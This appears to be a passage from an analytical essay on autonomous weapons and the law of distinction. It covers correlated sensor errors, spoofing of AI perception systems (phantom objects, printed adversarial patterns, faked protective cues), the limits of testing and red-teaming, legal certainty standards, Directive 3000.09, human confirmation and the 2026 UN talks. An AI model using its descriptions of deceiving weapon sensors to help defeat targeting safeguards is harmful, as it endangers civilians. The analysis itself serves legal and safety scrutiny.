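Requiring two sensors to agree can make the error rate very low if their errors are independent. In that case, if a camera and a radar each mistake 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, both will be wrong about only one in 10,000 civilian vehicles (0.01 × 0.01).

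The general formula, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses for redundant AI systems, has an extra term:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + Cov

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensors' error rates, and the covariance, Cov, measures how much their errors tend to occur together. If both sensors have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, then Cov = r × p(1 − p).

| Correlation between the errors | Both sensors wrong |
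|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes joint errors 11 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tried to make neural networks fail independently by giving them different training data, designs and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object, to imitate different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These were small academic tests on images such as handwritten characters, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a camera and a radar on a weapon.

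Some causes of joint failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that sensor failures can reasonably be assumed independent when sunlight blinds a camera but leaves the radar working. That assumption fails when software delays the data before the system combines them, or when a calibration fault shifts the sensors' positions relative to each other. Each sensor can then appear to work properly while the combined picture is wrong.

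An enemy can also look for a trick that defeats both sensors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes research in which a single object misled a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) at the same time. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated feeding a self-driving car's camera and lidar matching evidence of a car or pedestrian that wasn't there. The software reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%.

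Khan and Hasan altered recorded data and built no equipment, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do this to a moving vehicle. The detection network they used was originally designed for lidar data alone, so it is hard to tell how much the camera data mattered. Even so, agreement between sensors is evidence of a real object only if a false object would be unlikely to produce the same agreement.

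Combining sensors still makes an enemy's task harder, although disturbing one sensor can sometimes disrupt the combined result (*Agent-OBJ*, 2026). The foam boards that fooled both a camera and a thermal sensor in earlier tests had to be designed for both.

To see how much rare deceptions matter, suppose the two sensors really are independent, with a joint error rate of one in 10,000. In one encounter in 100, an enemy uses a trick that fools both sensors 70% of the time. The overall error rate is then

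0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.7%

This error rate is about 70 times the rate without deception. Nearly all the errors now come from the deception, so making either sensor more accurate in ordinary conditions would barely reduce them.

### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

A weapon can wrongly attack a protected person or wrongly spare an enemy. If the first mistake does harm A and the second does harm S, attacking has the lower expected harm only when the probability that the target is an enemy, P, satisfies

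P > A / (A + S)

If killing a civilian and sparing a fighter are equally harmful, attacking makes sense only when the target is more than 50% likely to be a fighter. If killing a civilian is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99%. In the crowd where 12% of civilian-looking people were fighters, attacking a civilian-looking person would make sense only if sparing a fighter did more than 7.6 times as much harm as killing a civilian. The law limits this choice, because attackers must presume that someone is a civilian in cases of doubt. But the formula explains why soldiers become more willing to shoot when they feel threatened.

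The Office of Technology Assessment describes the same pressure on tank crews. In a fight between tanks, the one that shoots first has a large advantage, so crews tend to treat an unknown tank as hostile unless something shows it is friendly. Crews who feel safe can wait until they are almost certain. In air-defence exercises, operators of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors because they couldn't fire until an aircraft was very close. Gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

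An autonomous weapon without a crew aboard should treat a protective cue, such as a medical code or raised hands, only as a reason to hold fire. The weapon should keep tracking the target, and the cue should not open a gate or switch off other defences, so that faking it prevents only one shot.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles send a medical code and 100 of them are enemy trucks sending it falsely. A weapon that ignores the code may attack the 900 real ambulances, while one that does not attack vehicles that send it will spare the 100 trucks. If nobody is near those trucks, the weapon's user has lost 100 chances to attack and may get others later.

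Holding fire is far more dangerous when a disguised attacker is about to reach people. A truck bomb that sends an ambulance's code may be seconds from a barracks gate, and a missile that sends an airliner's code may be seconds from a ship. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) calls mistaking a fighter for a civilian the most significant threat to the combatant who makes the mistake. A fighter can cause this mistake by hiding a weapon, travelling with a child or feeding false information into an intelligence network.

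Critics claimed that overly strict identification rules in the 1991 Gulf War let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down a US jet. The Pentagon said at the time that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet.

Defenders can often reduce the harm from a missed attacker without making the weapon more likely to fire. A barrier 200 metres from the barracks would stop real and fake ambulances for inspection. A second layer of defence gives the ship another chance to stop an attack. Where neither is possible, any firing threshold trades the defenders' safety against the patients'.

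Fear of spoofing can cause mistakes. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* considers a combatant who has good evidence that someone is a civilian but doesn't believe it, perhaps because it came through a channel the combatant doesn't trust.

### What testing can establish

Even without an enemy, very low error rates are difficult to prove. Suppose a weapon examines n civilian targets in a test and mislabels none of them. If its true false-hostile rate were f, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on f, at 95% confidence, of about

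f ≤ 3/n

A hundred error-free trials show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. To show that the rate is probably below 2.5 in a million, a tester needs 3/0.0000025, or 1.2 million, error-free trials. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 1.9 million trials. The trials must also differ, since a million frames of the same parked tractor amount to little more than one trial.

Gottschalk and colleagues applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They estimated that directly proving the perception software safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label.

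Using two sensors whose errors are independent would greatly reduce the testing needed. If a weapon errs only when both sensors err, each sensor can have an error rate of about 0.16%, because 0.0016 × 0.0016 is roughly 2.5 in a million. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, about 2,300 error-free trials of each sensor would be enough to show that rate. But their experiments did not find that sensor errors were independent, and showing directly that joint errors are rare takes many more trials.

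The 3/n rule assumes that encounters in the field come from the same pool as those in the test. An adaptive enemy breaks this assumption. After capturing a weapon or watching it operate, the enemy can look for inputs on which the weapon fails and use those.

Suppose a weapon passes all 1.2 million trials. The enemy then finds a trick that makes the weapon classify civilian cars as rocket launchers half the time, and uses it on one civilian car in 1,000. The false-hostile rate rises to at least 0.001 × 0.5, or 500 in a million, which is 200 times the limit the test supported. The test was sound, but it included no examples of the trick.

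Testers can measure the success rate of a particular deception with much less effort. If 300 varied attempts with the same trick all fail, its success rate is probably below 1%. That result applies only to the trick as tested and the current version of the software. A retrained network may have new weaknesses, and an enemy who learns that one pattern fails will try another.

Red-teaming, which means hiring people to attack the weapon before the enemy does, helps to find such weaknesses but can't show that none remain. A team that finds nothing in a month may have missed a weakness because its time and equipment were limited. An enemy may have years, a captured weapon and a better idea of how to attack it.

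## What standard of discrimination the law demands and where it can be met

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't require proof that a weapon will resist every trick, which no test can provide. The law sets no numerical threshold for either duty, so lawyers and governments have proposed four standards: near certainty, the belief of a reasonable commander, a record at least as good as a human's, and a fixed error rate.

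### Four standards of certainty

The standard of near certainty comes from American policy, not from the law of war. President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. In January 2015, a US strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that after hundreds of hours of surveillance, US officials had believed there were no civilians inside. The captors had kept the hostages out of sight. Because near certainty describes what the attacker believes, a good deception can produce it even when civilians are present.

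The reasonable commander standard has much firmer legal support. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never did so on the scale he feared, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had seemed real on the information he had. Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes the resulting "Rendulic Rule", under which courts judge commanders only on their assessment of the information reasonably available at the time. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, holding that soldiers must not attack a person if it isn't reasonable, in the circumstances and on the information they have, to believe that the person is a combatant.

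Military manuals differ mainly on how much doubt should stop an attack. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where *substantial* doubt remains, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Britain's 2004 manual takes the same position. The US Law of War Manual added a presumption of protection in 2023 but doesn't specify how much evidence an attacker needs to overcome it. All of these texts fit the reasonable commander standard better than a standard of near certainty.

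A commander using an autonomous weapon has to apply this standard before launch and may never learn of the particular vehicle the weapon hits. So the commander has to form a belief about whether the weapon, in this area and for the next hour, will attack only military objectives and cause no incidental harm beyond what the law permits.

The standard excuses commanders who were reasonably deceived, even when their attacks kill civilians. But it becomes stricter as knowledge of a deception spreads. A commander who has heard that a fake radar signal drew a missile onto a civilian car can no longer reasonably treat such a signal alone as proof of a military target.

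The third standard is that a weapon perform at least as well as a human. In discussing uniforms, Wood suggests that a weapon should match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could in a similar situation. No article of the Protocol contains this test, but it is appealing because it seems perverse to forbid a machine that would kill fewer civilians than the soldier it replaces.

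The trouble is that a machine can be better on average and much worse when someone is trying to fool it. Suppose a soldier mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters in ordinary conditions and 10% under deception, while a machine mistakes 0.5% and 50%. These figures are invented. If a share x of encounters involves deception, the machine makes fewer mistakes only when

0.005(1 − x) + 0.5x < 0.02(1 − x) + 0.1x

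which gives x < 3.6%. The enemy chooses x, so a comparison made in peacetime could reverse within a week of fighting. Copies of the same software also share their weaknesses. A pattern that fools one munition will probably fool 500, whereas soldiers differ in what they notice and can warn one another.

A fixed error rate suits engineers best, because a buyer can write it into a contract and test for it. Neither the Protocol nor the British or American manual sets one. Any single figure would also not account for how many civilians are nearby, and a rate measured without an adversary can rise sharply once the enemy learns how to deceive the weapon, as calculated in the previous section. A fixed rate is still useful as a minimum. A weapon that exceeds it in tests without deception should not be used in war, but passing those tests shows only that the weapon works when nobody is faking their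 identity.

The law therefore requires a reasonable belief. Whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on test results and on any reports that the enemy has learned to fake a cue.

### Is the weapon unlawful, or only some uses of it?

Critics of autonomous weapons think no commander could reasonably hold that belief. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that such weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. These critics hold that distinction requires human judgement about context and intention, which software lacks, so the weapons are incompatible with the principle wherever they are used. Wood cites a 2020 article by Elliot Winter in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* both as one source of this objection and as support for his own claim that machines can already match clothing to a uniform. The dispute is therefore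 only partly about what software can recognise.

Deception strengthens the critics' argument when the targets are people. An enemy can dress as a civilian, and the differences that remain are in intentions, which no sensor measures. The argument is much weaker when applied to a gun that shoots only at objects diving towards a ship at the speed of sound. A good disguise also fools soldiers, so the argument would count against them too.

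Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that the law mostly regulates how people use a weapon. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective. One that can't tell soldiers from civilians might still be lawful in a stretch of desert or ocean where there are no civilians. They also suggested that designers could program a weapon to hold fire when doubt about a target exceeds the level that would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

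The desert argument largely holds under deception, because safety depends on who is present, not on what the weapon recognises. If only soldiers are within reach, a fake can make the weapon waste a munition but can't make it kill a civilian. An enemy could still spoof the weapon's satellite navigation and send it outside the empty area, so it needs a second way to work out its position. The threshold of doubt works poorly against deception, because the software will assign high confidence to a good fake. The commander therefore has to treat every target identified by a compromised cue as uncertain.

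Wood goes further than Schmitt and Thurnher and argues that the law may sometimes *require* an autonomous weapon. His example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work in the building, and a few dozen more people are in an office block next door. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone inside the headquarters and put the people next door at some risk, or send in an armed quadcopter that recognises combat dress. The quadcopter is expected to kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

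One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the quadcopter picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that a machine doesn't attack anyone in the legal sense, since it only executes a process that a person started. That person directed both weapons at the headquarters, knowing that each would kill civilians. If the quadcopter violates distinction because it can't always tell a cleaner from a soldier, the bomb must violate it too, since it can't tell them apart at all.

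This seems right as far as it goes, and is the best answer to the assumption that forbidding the machine saves lives. But the example has two weaknesses. First, the estimate of three to five deaths assumes nobody is trying to raise the number. A bomb's blast has a physical limit, but the quadcopter's mistakes depend on what people are carrying, which the enemy can influence. If the quadcopter strays into the office block, its ammunition may be the only firm limit on how many people it kills.

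The second problem is surrender. The quadcopter is expected to kill every soldier in the building, yet Wood accepts in a footnote that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would be unlawful, because Article 40 of the Protocol forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. His exception for single-strike weapons doesn't cover a quadcopter going from room to room. It would therefore have to recognise raised hands and wounds, and the public evidence that it could do so is weak.

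The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or have target profiles representing people, which would cover the quadcopter. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, criminals and armed groups would get hold of such weapons.

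Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, excludes objects that can return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and then goes back to its ordinary route.

Of the four positions, the Red Cross's gives up the cues that are easiest to fake, including clothing, posture and carried objects. But faking is still possible, because a weapon detects only an object's signature, not whether the object is military "by nature," and someone can put a military signature on a civilian car. The ban would also rule out the quadcopter in cases where the lawful alternative really is a bomb. The choice between Wood and the Red Cross should depend mainly on how often that happens, which can't be determined from invented examples.

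### Limits that don't depend on recognition

Commanders can reduce the harm from faked identities by limiting how many people and vehicles the weapon examines and how many times it can fire, even if the weapon gets no better at detecting fakes.

Suppose a weapon searches a km² an hour for t hours in an area with ρ civilian vehicles per km², and mislabels a share f of them. It examines about ρat vehicles. If it carries m munitions, the expected number of mistaken attacks is at most

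min(m, ρatf)

If there are five civilian vehicles per km² and a weapon searches 10 km² an hour, it examines 300 civilian vehicles in a six-hour flight and 12.5 in a 15-minute flight. At a false-hostile rate of 0.1%, the long flight leads to at most 0.3 mistaken attacks on average and the short one to about 0.01. If the enemy marks one vehicle in 50 with a pattern that makes the weapon classify it as hostile half the time, the rate rises to about 1%. The long flight then leads to 3 mistaken attacks on average and the short one to about 0.13, unless the munitions run out first. A weapon with one warhead can make at most one mistaken attack, but an army that launches 50 of them can make up to 50.

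Each control leaves the enemy some way to respond.

| Control | What it does against fakes | What the enemy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Excludes cues such as clothing and carried objects | Put the signature of a permitted target on something else |
| Area | Keeps the weapon away from most civilians | Spoof its position, or place a decoy among people inside the area |
| Duration | Gives the enemy less time to react, and civilians less time to arrive | Prepare the deception in advance |
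| Number of attacks | Caps the harm from a trick that works every time | Waste the munitions on decoys |
| Ability to abort | Lets people stop the weapon when they discover a trick | Jam the abort signal, or forge one to disarm the weapon |

Aborting requires a secure link and a rule for what happens when the link fails. If the weapon stops attacking when it loses contact, a jammer can protect every real target in the area. If it continues, nobody can recall it after discovering the deception. Stopping is the safer default where civilians are present. A ship under missile attack can't safely stop defending itself, but its operators are on board with the weapon and don't need a radio link.

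The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has considered most of these controls. Its draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) calls for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate or destroy the weapon. It also advises states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including through learning in the field.

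The draft contains no provision on an enemy who deceives the weapon. The closest provision prohibits using a weapon if users can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Read seriously, that would forbid sending one into a town after the enemy has learned to steer the weapon's fire, because the user can't anticipate whom the enemy will choose as the next victim.

### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

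Before using a new weapon, states that have joined the Protocol must determine under Article 36 whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a state has to consider the weapon's normal, expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse. Normal use includes encountering deception, since camouflage and decoys are common in war.

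A weapons review is more useful when it sets conditions for use. For example, it might permit a weapon to attack armour only in cleared areas, for a set number of minutes, and while a named cue remains reliable. When the enemy learns to fake that cue, the permission lapses until the weapon is reviewed again. The GGE on LAWS's draft calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. It doesn't call for one when only the enemy's behaviour changes, which may be just as important.

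The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't prohibit any class of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

The directive has stricter requirements on deception than the UN draft. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its radio link, it may not choose targets that an authorised operator hasn't selected. Without this rule, an adversary could cause the weapon to choose its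 own targets by jamming the link.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against missile salvos. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. New deceptions and urgent needs tend to arise at the same time in war, so the waiver could remove senior scrutiny when it would be most valuable.

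Testers can interpret "realistic and practicable" loosely or strictly. Under a loose reading, a few dummy tanks on a range would be enough. Under a strict one, a separate team would get a copy of the weapon, its software and several months to try to fool it, on the assumption that the enemy will capture one. The team should try to make the weapon overlook military objects and also to make it attack harmless ones, which few published tests have attempted. The testers should also report how much effort each trick took, because a weakness that an enemy can exploit with a printed label is more urgent than one that takes a laboratory to exploit.

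### Does a human catch the fake?

Many governments would have a person confirm each target. How much this helps depends on whom the deception was designed to fool. If a printed pattern makes software classify a bus as a rocket launcher, an operator watching the video will still see a bus. Human confirmation should be good at catching adversarial patterns and backdoors, provided the operator sees the image and not only a box labelled "launcher". It should help less against a plywood tank, a stolen ambulance or a false surrender, because these are meant to fool people. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers probably fooled people watching drone video.

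The most thoroughly documented failure of human confirmation involved no deception. On 29 August 2021, shortly after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members, American drone crews and analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack, but he worked for an American aid organisation and was loading containers of water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The commander responsible said afterwards that the strike cell had been reasonably certain of the target.

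Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the Kabul strike, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias, among other errors, and reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He recommended that the strike cell include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. That is probably better than adding another person to approve the target, because the strike already involved many people who agreed with one another.

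Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion, though it rarely involves an enemy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulation, with advice from a machine or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too readily, while those with the most knowledge did so less. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system, as they had been trained to do.

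The usual workload, in which most targets are real, makes fakes even harder to catch. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 10 are fakes. A careful operator rejects six of the fakes and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 990 real targets, or about 50, so about 50 of the 56 refusals are wrong. A superior reviewing that record would see the operator as an obstacle, although the six correct refusals may have saved a family. Commanders who want operators to catch fakes have to tolerate many mistaken refusals. They should also insert known fakes into the queue, as airport security services do with images of weapons, to check that operators are still paying attention.

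Confirmation works best when the operator has a source that the deceiver doesn't control, such as a second drone viewing from another direction, a call to the aid organisation, or an hour of earlier video. An operator with only ten seconds and the weapon's own camera is mainly checking whether the software has made a mistake that a person wouldn't, which is useful but is only weak verification.

### Where the treaty talks stood in late 2026

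The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements a "monumental result". They cover what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, the need for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped.

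The draft had lost at least one substantive limit before that final session. Earlier versions restricted the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC pointed out in August that the new draft had dropped this restriction and did not ban targeting people, but still urged governments to start negotiating on that text.

In another United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon clearly falls within the definition only in the second case. But deception can create the same recognition problem in both cases, because after the attackers have chosen a formation, the enemy can slip a decoy into it, or withdraw it and let civilian traffic take its place.

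Governments also disagree about what they agreed to. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told the United Nations meeting that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. It added that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has. The United Nations transcript shows that Russia wants each state to decide for itself what form human control takes.

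The November conference in Geneva then failed to authorise treaty negotiations. JURIST reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol.

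During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST makes the weaker claim that the same 98 support a binding instrument or are *open* to negotiating one. Either way, a few determined opponents can block a large majority under the convention's consensus rule. So for at least the next two years, the standard remains the general law and whatever each army adds to it.

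### The standard applied to four settings

#### Missile defence at sea

A close-in gun on a warship selects targets mainly by speed and heading. To imitate an incoming missile, an enemy has to send something fast towards the ship, and shooting it down is usually the right decision. Few civilian objects fly fast and straight at a warship. The gun also has a short range, and its crew supervises it. A captain who switches it to automatic during a missile attack, with no civilian traffic nearby, can easily meet the reasonable-commander standard.

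Decoys can still cause accidents. In February 1991, the American battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The automatic gun on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

The case for automatic fire is weaker for longer-range missiles and slower targets. An attack drone may fly no faster than a light aircraft, so speed doesn't distinguish it from a lost civilian plane. At longer ranges, the ship must again rely on IFF, transponder codes and radio calls, which failed or misled the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. A rule that permits automatic fire at close, supersonic targets shouldn't extend to everything that approaches.

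#### Radar-homing weapons

An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, and its signal can be distinctive, so attacking one with an anti-radiation missile is among the uses that Wood considers predictable. The attack is no longer predictable if someone imitates the signal from somewhere else, such as a parked car. Not all military radar signals are distinctive, since some warships use the same navigation radars as merchant vessels.

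Operators can protect a radar by switching it off, and a missile that loses its target may land elsewhere. In April 1999, a missile that a NATO aircraft had fired at a Yugoslav radar damaged a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria.

Such a weapon can meet the standard when other sources have confirmed the target radar's location, the search area is small, and few civilians are nearby. It cannot meet the standard if it loiters over a city for hours, waiting for any matching signal, when the enemy is known to use false emitters. A camera that checks for an antenna would help, though the enemy could add a dummy antenna to a false emitter.

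#### Armour in open ground

Tanks in empty country are the best case for a weapon that relies on shape and heat. Most deceptions there protect the tank or waste the munition, which hurts the attacker rather than civilians. The danger to civilians is that the weapon will mistake farm or construction machinery for a tank. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons detect engine noise or ground vibrations, which makes confusion with heavy machinery more likely.

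Whether ground counts as "open" depends on who is there that day. Farmers return to their fields between battles, and refugees use the same roads as armoured columns. Wood adds that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults. A weapon restricted to armour would spare those vehicles, including the ones carrying assault troops. An army under pressure will be tempted to widen the target profile to include cars, and telling combatants from civilians will then no longer be easy in that setting.

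A commander could reasonably expect an autonomous weapon to hit military objectives if reconnaissance is recent, the search lasts minutes, the number of attacks is capped and the target profile is limited to armoured vehicles. The weapon would still have to spare crews who climb out and surrender. Without the reconnaissance, the same weapon used in the same area might not meet the legal standard.

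#### People in a town

Here the weapon has to rely on the cues that are easiest to fake and hardest to interpret. Wood concedes that when fighters wear no uniform and no one is fighting, telling them from civilians will probably be practically impossible for both soldiers and machines.

A weapon that waited until someone joined the fighting would hold fire nearly all the time. Before shooting, its software would have to detect a gun, determine whom it was pointed at, and rule out that the person holding it was a frightened shopkeeper or a policeman. No published test shows a drone doing this reliably in a street, even when nobody is trying to fool it.

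Limits on area and duration help less in towns than elsewhere, because a single block can hold hundreds of people. A commander could still send an autonomous weapon into one building that other evidence had shown was a headquarters, as in Wood's example. The case for the attack would then rest on what people had learned about the building, and the soldiers inside would still need a way to surrender. No commander in late 2026 has enough evidence to form the belief the law requires for sending a weapon to search a town for fighters.
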